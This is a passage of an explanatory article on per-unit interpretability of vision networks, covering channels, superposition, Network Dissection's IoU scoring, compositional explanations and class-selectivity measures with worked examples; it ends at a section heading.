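# Per-unit interpretability of vision networks: what it measures and how it is scored

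## What a unit is and what it means to understand one

Per-unit interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what makes one unit of a vision network respond. A vision network is a neural network that computes something from an image, such as which of a thousand kinds of object the image shows. The computation runs through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers using weights, which are numerical settings that training has adjusted. A unit is one of the many elements that make up a layer. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, or roughly 84,000 per model. They published the final version later that year as *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

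Research on single units belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that aims to understand the internal processing of neural networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, describe the hope that researchers who know which features each unit is sensitive to could then identify circuits. A feature here is a property of the image, such as a curve, a fur texture or a dog's head. A circuit is a group of connected units that together carry out a recognisable computation.

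The practice of interpreting single units comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s researchers began to find single cells in the visual system that fire reliably for one kind of stimulus. Horace Barlow found cells that respond to dots on a contrasting background, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells that respond to lines of a particular orientation and width. In 1972 Barlow proposed as a general doctrine that individual sensory neurons encode individually meaningful features. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues trace this history in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) and add that neuroscientists have since moved much of their attention from single neurons to populations.

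### Channels and neurons

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over this grid. The filter is a block of weights, say five positions high and five wide. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often one that keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The results form a new grid, called the activation map, with one value per position. Because the filter is the same everywhere, a high value means the same thing anywhere in the map.

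A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, called a channel. The next layer takes all these maps as input, so its filters can combine channels. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. One of its channels responds to cars, and its weights favour windows in the upper part of the filter's area and wheels in the lower part.

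The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses it for a channel's value at a single position. Other writers, including Olah in *Zoom In*, use it for the whole channel. The filter is the same at every position, so the channel is the more natural thing to study, and most work on convolutional networks takes it as the unit.

Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) has a weight for every number in the input, rather than a filter that slides across it, and produces one number. MLPs matter for vision mostly because vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, contain them. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. In the model ViT-B/16, a patch measures 16 by 16 pixels and its list has 768 numbers. In each of the model's 12 blocks, an attention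 layer mixes information across the patches, and then a small MLP, called the feedforward layer, processes every patch separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768.

Studies of vision transformers usually take the 3072 neurons in the middle of each feedforward layer as their units, because of a result in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022). Ghiasi and colleagues first generated images that strongly activate single entries of the keys, queries and values, the lists from which an attention layer computes how patches influence one another. The images were high-frequency patterns that nobody could interpret, and those for early and deep layers looked alike. The same procedure gave recognisable images for the feedforward neurons. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the network represents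 so many concepts with 768 numbers that each number has to stand for several, while the 3072-dimensional layer has room to represent them separately.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adopted this choice and inspected only the feedforward layers of their transformers. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) similarly defines a neuron as the activation of the output of the feedforward module's first linear layer. However, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel write that they follow the earlier study but describe the layers they scored as the linear layers in each attention head, a different place in the block.

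A feedforward neuron has one value per patch, so it too produces a map. ViT-B/16 divides an input of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. These maps preserve location surprisingly well. For one photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, Ghiasi and colleagues found a neuron with high values on almost all the stony patches and low values on the lizard.

### From a map to one number

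To rank images by how strongly they activate a unit, a researcher needs one number per image. The usual choice is the spatial mean, the average of the activation map. For a map of height *H* and width *W* with the value $a_{ij}$ at each position, it is

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}.$$

Both Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel and Klindt and colleagues use it for convolutional layers.

The choice between the mean and the maximum can change how images rank. Suppose a channel's map is 14 by 14, giving 196 positions. For one image, the channel has the value 9.8 at one position and zero at the other 195, so its mean is 9.8 / 196 = 0.05. For another image, it has the value 0.05 at every position, so its mean is also 0.05. The two images tie when ranked by mean, but their maxima, 9.8 and 0.05, differ by a factor of 196.

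Two activation maps can have the same spatial mean even if one comes from a single small, clear instance of the pattern, such as a bird's eye in a wide landscape, and the other from a faint trace of it across the whole picture. The mean does not show where the channel responds, how much of the image the response covers or how strong it is at its peak. This matters because the ranking determines which images an observer later sees as examples of the unit's behaviour. Ranking by the mean favours images in which the pattern repeats or fills the frame, while ranking by the maximum favours a single strong instance and can let one outlier value put an image at the top. In layers whose values can be negative, such as normalization layers, taking the mean can also cancel a positive response in one part of the image against a negative one in another.

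How much averaging loses also depends on the layer. In the last layer of a vision transformer, Ghiasi and colleagues found a shopping-cart neuron whose map is nearly uniform, so averaging that map loses very little.

When each unit's response to an image is a single number, a layer of *N* units maps each image *x* to a point *f*(*x*) in an *N*-dimensional activation space. Each unit is one axis of that space. Researchers can also study any other direction *u* as if it were a unit by computing $f_u(x) = f(x) \cdot u$, a weighted sum of the units' activations. In the wide sense, "unit" includes such directions.

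### Exemplars and feature visualizations

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of images through the network and sort them by the unit's activation. Most of the studies use ImageNet, whose training set holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The top-ranked images are called positive exemplars and the bottom-ranked ones negative exemplars. If the positive exemplars all show striped fabric and the negative ones show plain walls and sky, an observer has a fair idea of what the unit responds to.

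Feature visualization produces a new image instead. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats these steps many times. Without constraints, this produces what Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call a neural network optical illusion, an image of noise and fine meaningless patterns to which the unit responds strongly. They therefore constrain the image. One can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift, rotate and scale the image slightly before each step so that only patterns that are robust to these changes survive, or restrict the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. The last method gives the most realistic images, but it makes it hard to tell which features come from the unit and which from the generative model.

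The two techniques fail in different ways. An exemplar can contain things that merely accompany the cause of the activation. Feature visualization adds only what raises the activation, but a single optimised image tends to show only one facet of a unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert discuss a GoogLeNet channel whose optimised image shows eyes and downward curves, as if the channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images at once and penalised similarity among them, some showed fur texture but no eyes. Consistent with this, one exemplar was a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

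For scoring, an explanation is whatever an observer receives about the unit. Explanations can be exemplars, feature visualizations, short texts, or heatmaps, which mark the regions of an image where the unit responds.

### Units with several meanings

Some units respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 55 of the GoogLeNet layer mixed4e, whose exemplars contain cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues think these don't share some subtle property, because the feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature monosemantic. The neuroscience term for polysemanticity is mixed selectivity. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites reports of similar vision neurons by Nguyen and colleagues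 in 2016 and by Mu and Andreas in 2020.

The definition in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) requires that the features be unrelated. GoogLeNet also has a unit for dog heads that responds whether the head faces left or right. The two kinds of image differ considerably, but most people would call them two cases of one feature. A person has to judge where cases become unrelated.

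Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic units exist. It holds that a layer as a whole stores more features than it has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as *m* features in *d* dimensions, with $m \gg d$. A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. Features stored along these directions interfere a little, which does no harm as long as they seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues found an apparent case in GoogLeNet, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mostly detect dogs. Few photographs show both cars and dogs, so a later layer can still tell them apart.

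Under superposition, a feature's direction rarely coincides with an axis, so a single unit picks up a share of many features and we would expect polysemantic units. They need not dominate, however. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues built a small network that had both clean and polysemantic neurons. A polysemantic unit also doesn't prove superposition. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random initial weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with more neurons than features.

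### Understanding as a relation

Per-unit interpretability is how well an observer understands a unit, as measured by a stated task with a stated kind of explanation. Every score comes from an observer who receives an explanation of the unit and uses it to perform a task. Unlike average activation, interpretability is therefore not a property of the unit alone, because it also depends on the explanation, the observer and the task.

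Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel acknowledge this about their own Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which replaces the observer with an image-similarity model. They write that the score is "not a general property of a unit" but depends on the method that generates the explanations. They suggest that taking the highest value over several explanation methods could give a general score. That would help somewhat, but the score would cover only the methods tried and would still depend on the observer and the task.

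The observer matters because people bring different knowledge. A dog breeder may see what nine photographs have in common when other people see only nine dogs. The task matters at least as much. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that a person may be able to predict where in an image a feature fires but not describe it, or may name it easily but fail to point to it. They also criticise the common task of choosing which of two new images activates the unit more, because people can answer correctly by elimination if they have noticed what the unit does *not* respond to.

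A definition with so many free terms lets researchers measure different things under the same name, and to some extent they have. But a definition of interpretability that makes no reference to people is hard to find. Klindt and colleagues doubt that anyone can state necessary and sufficient conditions for such a concept, and they instead study empirically what people judge to be interpretable. Under a definition that depends on people, a score means little unless the explanation, observer and task are specified.

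Interpretability is easy to confuse with selectivity. Selectivity is how much more a unit responds to one class or concept than to others, and one can compute it from activations and labels without testing whether anyone understands the unit. A curve detector is easy to understand but has low class selectivity, because it responds to curves in images of nearly every class. A highly selective unit can also be hard to understand, since it might respond to a single class because of a fine texture that no observer notices.

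Causal importance is how much the network's output depends on the unit. Colin and colleagues assess it separately from understanding, without assuming that people can understand a feature because it is important. For each test image, they compute which features contribute most to the model's prediction, then ask people to make sense of the top three.

Monosemanticity is closer to interpretability, and some researchers treat the two as the same. Klindt and colleagues call a direction interpretable if it detects a single feature or concept. But a direction could detect a single feature that nobody understands. Colin and colleagues tested directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks designed to extract monosemantic directions from a layer, and found that people understood the directions from some models better than those from others. Either some of the directions were not monosemantic,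 or monosemantic directions differ in how well people understand them, and probably both are true.

Finally, explaining a single decision means saying why the network gave a particular output for one image, such as why it called a photograph an ambulance. Much of the wider literature on explainable AI is about such decisions, and it often uses heatmaps of the pixels that mattered. Per-unit interpretability concerns what a unit does across all images. The tools overlap, since a heatmap can also show where a unit fires, but even an excellent explanation of one decision may not tell us what the units behind it do.

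### Four test cases

The unit that fires for cars and cats is polysemantic, but it is still interpretable on some tasks. Most people who see exemplars of both kinds should be able to say that a new photograph of a car will activate it more than a photograph of a beach. If the task is to name the one concept that the unit detects, there is no correct answer. The explanation matters as well, since an observer who sees a single feature visualization showing only whiskers will be wrong about half of the unit's behaviour. Olah and colleagues accept that one can study such units case by case. They worry about the connections, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

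The opposite case is a consistent pattern that nobody can name. GoogLeNet has a family of units that respond where fine detail lies on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other. These units at first confused Olah and colleagues, who now call them high-low frequency detectors and think they help to find the edges of objects in front of an out-of-focus background. Before the name existed, a patient observer might have sorted new images correctly or pointed to the right spot, but would have failed a naming task, and a list of everyday concepts would have contained no match. By the definition above, finding a description changed the units' interpretability because it changed the observers, even though the units stayed the same.

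If a unit's output is constant, no image activates it more than any other, so it has no exemplars and there is no prediction to get right. Its score is therefore undefined rather than low. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel exclude any unit whose highest and lowest activation over the whole ImageNet training set differ by less than 10⁻⁸, reasoning that it has no behaviour to understand. Of their 835 models, 256 had no such units, while in 89 they made up more than 1% of units and in 22 more than 5%. The test uses only ImageNet, so an excluded unit might still respond to other images, such as X-rays.

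A unit can be interpretable even in an untrained network, where the weights are random. A random filter still responds more to some images than to others, and the difference may be as simple as brightness or colour, in which case the exemplars will resemble each other. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tracked a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, through its training, the average MIS was already well above chance before training began. It then rose to about 0.93 within the first pass through the data. The definition requires only that an observer can work out when the unit responds, not that the unit has learned anything or that the network uses it. The starting value also means that a raw score depends partly on the images and the architecture, so one should compare it with that of an untrained network before attributing it to training.

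Researchers have turned the understanding of a unit into a number by asking one of five questions:

- Does the unit match a label? Here the score is the overlap between the unit's activation map and image regions that people have marked with the name of a concept.
- Does it pick out a class? This takes only the unit's activations and the class labels of the images.
- Can a person predict it? Participants study an explanation and then choose which of two new images activates the unit more.
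- Do its top images look alike? An image-similarity model answers this without any participants.
- Can a person locate or name what it detects? Participants click on a new image or write a short description.

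## Whether a unit matches a labelled concept

Asking people to describe the top images of every unit takes a lot of work when a network has thousands of units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used photographs in which annotators had already marked the pixels belonging to each lamp, wheel or patch of grass. It defines interpretability as alignment with a human-interpretable concept. The explanation of a unit is a single label, such as "lamp", and the score is how closely the areas where the unit responds most strongly coincide with the areas marked as lamps.

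### The labelled images

The method needs images in which the locations of many concepts are labelled. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to the conference talk presenting the method (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Software assigned one of eleven colour names to every pixel.

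| Kind of concept | Labels | Average number of images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The label counts add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, perhaps because some words appear under more than one kind.

A pixel in Broden can carry several labels. Bau and colleagues give the example of a black pixel that a source dataset labels "left front cat leg", which Broden labels as cat, leg and black. They merged synonyms, ignored words for position, and kept only labels with at least ten images.

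### From activations to a score

The procedure for one unit *k* has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image *x* through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Collect the values from all positions in all images and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours.
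4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
5. For each concept *c*, compare this mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry the label *c*.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

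The IoU is 1 if the two areas coincide everywhere and 0 if they never overlap. The sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so an image with a large lamp counts for more than one with a small lamp. The sums exclude images with no label of the same kind as *c*, since a photograph without object labels can't be used to check whether a unit detects objects.

Each unit gets its own threshold because units differ in the range of their activations. A shared threshold of 5, say, might mark half of every image for one unit and nothing for another. Setting each threshold from the unit's own distribution of activations makes every unit mark roughly the same total area.

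Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes this threshold for several concepts, it counts only for the one with the highest IoU. They score a layer by the number of distinct concepts its units detect, which they call the number of unique detectors, so twenty dog detectors add only one to the score. They compare whole networks mostly by the score of the last convolutional layer.

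### A worked example

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels in total. Each unit's mask then covers 50,000 pixels, or 0.5% of the total. The table shows four units and the concept each might match.

| Concept | Pixels in the mask | Pixels with the label | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 50,000 | 40,000 | 18,000 | 72,000 | 0.25 |
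| Doorknob | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.02 |
| Sky | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.025 |
| Sofa | 50,000 | 50,000 | 3,850 | 96,150 | 0.04 |

The lamp unit is a good detector by the standards of the method, although almost two thirds of its mask lies outside the lamps.

The doorknob unit covers every doorknob pixel, but it also fires on 49,000 pixels that show something else, so its IoU is too low to count as a match. This is the right result if the unit responds to anything round and shiny. However, a unit that responded most strongly to doorknobs would get the same score, because the threshold always selects 50,000 pixels. In this example, no concept with fewer than 2,000 pixels can reach an IoU of 0.04.

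The sky unit fails for the opposite reason. It fires only on sky, but its mask is too small to cover much of the sky. No concept that covers more than 1.25 million pixels, or 12.5% of the total, can pass. On the real dataset these limits are only approximate, because each sum leaves out some of the images.

The sofa unit just passes, though more than 92% of its mask lies on things other than sofas.

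### What the counts showed in 2017

Bau and colleagues applied the method to the convolutional networks of the time. The smallest, AlexNet, has five convolutional layers, called conv1 to conv5. Some networks had learned to classify objects from ImageNet, and others to classify scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, from a dataset called Places. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but later comparisons between models followed the same pattern.

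Colours and textures dominated in conv1 and conv2 of AlexNet, while most object and part detectors appeared in conv5. People's descriptions of the same units show a similar shift. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, reports that 36 of the 57 conv1 units with a valid description were colour units and 2 were object units. In conv5, 12 of the 194 were colour units and 114 were object units.

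Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, later found the same trend near the end of VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers. The units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, the layer with the most object and part concepts was instead in the middle, and it had 41 part units and 19 object units.

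Among architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places had more than networks trained on ImageNet. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give exact counts of object detectors in the last convolutional layer for the two ends of this ranking:

| Network | Training images | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Distinct objects |
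|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

When both are trained on Places, ResNet-152 detects about twice as many distinct objects as AlexNet, but it has eight times as many units. Dividing by the number of units reverses the order, with 0.16 distinct objects per unit for AlexNet and 0.04 for ResNet-152. The networks differ less in the share of units that detect some object, which is 32% for AlexNet and 38% for ResNet-152. Zhou and colleagues also report the ratio of unique detectors to units, which is highest for VGG. They prefer the plain count because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers, but they acknowledge that it may favour large networks. The count also doesn't measure how understandable a typical unit is.

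The training task strongly affected which detectors a network developed. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from a task that needs no human labels, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or putting the pieces of a cut-up image back in order. AlexNets trained this way had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained with labels. The network that restored colours had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it received only grey images. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to write captions, and it developed many object detectors.

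Bau and colleagues then varied the training of a single AlexNet on Places:

- **Random starting weights** made little difference. Three repetitions reached similar numbers of detectors.
- **Dropout** randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Without it, there were more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.
- **Batch normalization** rescales a layer's activations during training. It reduced the number of detectors significantly, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, since they found that random rotations also destroy most detectors.
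- **Width** increased the count up to a point. Tripling conv5 from 256 to 768 units, in a version of AlexNet with a simpler final stage, produced many more unique detectors at similar accuracy. Going on to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

The batch normalization result is the most useful of these because it shows that one can't infer the number of detectors in a network from its accuracy.

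Detectors also change when a network learns a new task. Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept. Most of the units that changed switched to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour, and one switched from white dogs to waterfalls. This suggests that a unit can respond to a simpler visual pattern that its old and new concepts share but its label doesn't describe.

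### Formulas instead of single labels

Many units respond to something that no single label describes. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas therefore combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. For example, the formula "water OR river" covers every pixel that carries either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones. The score is still the IoU between the unit's mask and the area the formula covers.

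There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They score all single labels, keep the ten best, combine each with further labels, keep the ten best results, and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length. This can miss the best formula, because part of it may score too poorly to be kept in an early round. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this weakness.

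Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. For example, the best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its best ten-label formula also includes baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The formula shows that "bullring" was a poor description and that the unit detects sports fields in general.

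But the higher IoU is no evidence that the unit has become easier to understand. The unit hasn't changed, and a complete search over longer formulas can never give a lower maximum, because all the shorter formulas are still available. Adding a label with OR also raises the IoU quite easily. Let *I* be the number of pixels in both the mask and the current formula, and *U* the number in either. Suppose a new label, which doesn't overlap the formula, adds *i* pixels inside the mask and *o* pixels outside it. The IoU rises whenever

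$$\frac{I+i}{U+o} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad \frac{i}{o} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

If the IoU starts at the mean of 0.059, a new label raises it as long as it adds at least one pixel inside the mask for every 16 outside, even if the label is quite unrelated to the others.

Suppose a unit responds to both cats and cars, and its mask covers 50,000 pixels. Cats cover 40,000 pixels, 8,000 of them in the mask, so the IoU for "cat" is 8,000 / 82,000 = 0.10. Cars cover another 60,000 pixels, 9,000 of them in the mask, so the IoU for "cat OR car" is 17,000 / 133,000 = 0.13. The formula describes the unit more completely, but the score is higher because the formula lists the unrelated meanings of a polysemantic unit.

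Mu and Andreas had to separate the two cases by hand, inspecting 128 random units with their formulas of length ten. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. IoU doesn't reproduce this division. In their examples with formulas of length three, a unit labelled "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower", which most people would recognize as a tower detector, scores 0.06. A unit labelled "bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront", which Mu and Andreas count as polysemantic, scores 0.08.

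Some units have a clear visual theme but a formula whose labels have no obvious connection. One such unit has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Its images all contain vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 were of this kind.

### Whether agreement with a label is understanding

The rails unit shows the main problem with the method's premise. A unit can have a low IoU because it has no clear meaning or because its meaning isn't on the list of labelled concepts. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept missing from Broden. They add that a unit that detects something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may get a low IoU with the broader label "chair". GoogLeNet's high-low frequency detectors would have the same problem.

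Zhou and colleagues used human raters to compare Network Dissection's automatic labels with human descriptions. They took descriptions that people had written for the units of an AlexNet trained on Places, and kept the units whose description other raters confirmed. Raters then saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing whether the phrase came from a person or from Network Dissection. In conv5, 194 of 256 units had a confirmed description. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In conv1, 57 of 96 units had a confirmed description, but raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, against 82% of the human ones. Even in conv5, raters accepted only 39% of the automatic labels for texture units, against 96% of the human ones.

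This supports the object and scene labels in late layers fairly well, but the other labels poorly. The raters judged whether a label fitted, and only for units that people had already described. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a unit with an IoU of 0.2 is easier to understand than one with an IoU of 0.05, which we would want to know before using IoU as a measure of interpretability.

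The opposite worry is that a unit may pass the cut-off while mostly responding to something else. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises Bau and colleagues for setting the cut-off at 0.04 without explanation and notes that even the best examples reach only about 0.3. The units illustrated in *Network Dissection* to compare architectures range from 0.058 to 0.293. The criticism has some force, since most of the places where the sofa unit above fires are not sofas.

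Still, an IoU of 0.04 is much better than chance. In the example, sofas cover 0.5% of all pixels, so a mask placed at random would contain about 250 sofa pixels, while the sofa unit's mask contains 3,850. Coarse activation maps also lower IoU. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a mask can't follow an object's outline closely. A unit may also respond to only one part of an object, such as an airplane's tail, and still reliably indicate that the object is there.

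In the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, for example, unit 150 of that layer has an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. Yet a simple threshold on its peak activation separates ImageNet's airplane classes from the other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The unit is quite good at detecting that an image contains an airplane, though poor at marking where it is. The same 2023 critique claims that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cut-off, which is hard to reconcile with the 774 object detectors that Zhou and colleagues counted among 2,048 units.

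The results depend on two thresholds. Changing the IoU cut-off changes how many detectors each network has, but Bau and colleagues report that the networks' ranking stays the same. The activation threshold matters more, because it can change what a unit appears to detect. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of activations that counts as a response from 0.25% to 4%. They found fewer objects when the share was below the usual 0.5%, while larger shares led more units to match general concepts such as colours and textures. A painting detector and a horse detector, for example, both became detectors of brown.

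The horse unit responds most strongly to horses and more weakly to brown things in general, so "horse" and "brown" are both correct labels. A threshold that keeps only the top 0.5% of activations captures just the response to horses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) therefore computes the IoU for chosen ranges of activation, so that weaker responses can be described separately.

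The choice of labelled images may also have influenced the comparison between networks. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and dog detectors were the most common object detectors in the networks trained on it. Broden labels every breed "dog", so two units that respond to different breeds count as one unique detector. But Broden has 468 scene labels and takes many of its objects from images of scenes. The advantage of Places over ImageNet could therefore partly reflect how well Broden's vocabulary suits a network that classifies scenes. The ResNet counts are consistent with this, since the ImageNet version has more object detectors in total than the Places version but fewer distinct ones.

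Later versions changed the images and labels. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-made labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to which concept. This lets researchers score a unit on images that nobody has labelled, but the segmentation model's mistakes affect the score. They used 1,825 concepts and counted the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) tests formulas on other collections, including one with 459 labels. IoU scores from different set-ups aren't comparable.

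Within a fixed set-up, however, the method has advantages. Every step is explicit, and Bau, Zhou and colleagues provide the code on the project's website, so anyone can repeat a measurement and get the same result. Testing a new model requires no new human answers, because people have already labelled the images. The method also gives each unit a definite label, which makes mistakes easy to find. For example, anyone who looks at the images for unit 106 can see that "bullring" is too narrow.

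*CoSy* (2024) points out that Network Dissection and its extension to formulas can only be used with images whose pixels are labelled, and are mainly suitable for convolutional units. Methods that describe units in free text are not limited to a fixed vocabulary, but someone then has to check whether the description is right.

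## Whether a unit picks out a class, and whether the network needs it

Measuring class selectivity takes much less labelling than Network Dissection, because every ImageNet photograph already has a class label. A researcher records a unit's activation for each photograph and checks whether one class stands out. But researchers define "stands out" in several ways, and their measures often give conflicting results for the same unit.

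### Measures of class selectivity

The strictest measure is localist selectivity. A unit is localist for a class *A* if every image of *A* activates it more than any image of another class does. Neuroscientists call such a unit a grandmother cell, after a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother.

Precision is the share of a unit's top-ranked images that belong together. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated a unit most, asked people what the images showed, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of the images fitted the answer. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) approximated this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* by counting how many of the top 60 images came from the same ImageNet class.

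Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) uses all the images. If $\mu_A$ is the unit's mean activation over the images of class *A* and $\mu_{\neg A}$ its mean over all other images, then

$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

*A* is normally the class with the highest mean. The score is 0 if the two means are equal and 1 if only images of *A* activate the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted this index from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They used the spatial mean as a channel's activation.

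Signal-detection measures treat the unit as a classifier that answers "yes" whenever its activation exceeds a threshold *t*. The hit rate *H*, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of the images of *A* above the threshold. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of all other images above it. Psychologists often combine the two into d-prime, $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Gale and colleagues instead use informedness, which is simply $H - F$, and take its highest value over all classes and thresholds:

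$$\text{maximum informedness} = \max_{A,\,t}\,\bigl[H_A(t) - F_A(t)\bigr].$$

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. They also report recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's images that rank above the first image from any other class.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 100 classes, including "fire engine", with 1,000 images each. Suppose also that a unit responds to raised ladders. Its activation is 10 for the 100 fire engine images with a raised ladder and 5 for 990 images from other classes, mostly of cranes. It is 0 for all other images, including the remaining 900 fire engine images.

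| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 60 | 60 / 60 | 1.00 |
| CCMAS | (1 − 0.05) / (1 + 0.05) | 0.90 |
| Localist selectivity | 900 fire engines rank below the cranes | No |
| Hit rate, threshold between 5 and 10 | 100 / 1,000 | 0.10 |
| False-alarm rate, same threshold | 0 / 99,000 | 0.00 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.10 − 0.00 | 0.10 |
| d-prime, threshold between 0 and 5 | *z*(0.10) − *z*(0.01) | 1.04 |

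The table uses the lower threshold for d-prime because d-prime is infinite when there are no false alarms.

This unit misses 90% of fire engines, though anyone who looked only at its top 60 images would call it a fire-engine detector. Its precision is perfect because precision is computed only from the top images. Its CCMAS is high because the unit is inactive for nearly all images of other classes, which makes their mean activation tiny.

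CCMAS can also be misleadingly low. Gale and colleagues construct a unit that responds strongly to everything but slightly more to one class, so that all its top images belong to that class. The unit has perfect precision but a CCMAS of only 0.06.

### Why Gale and colleagues found no object detectors

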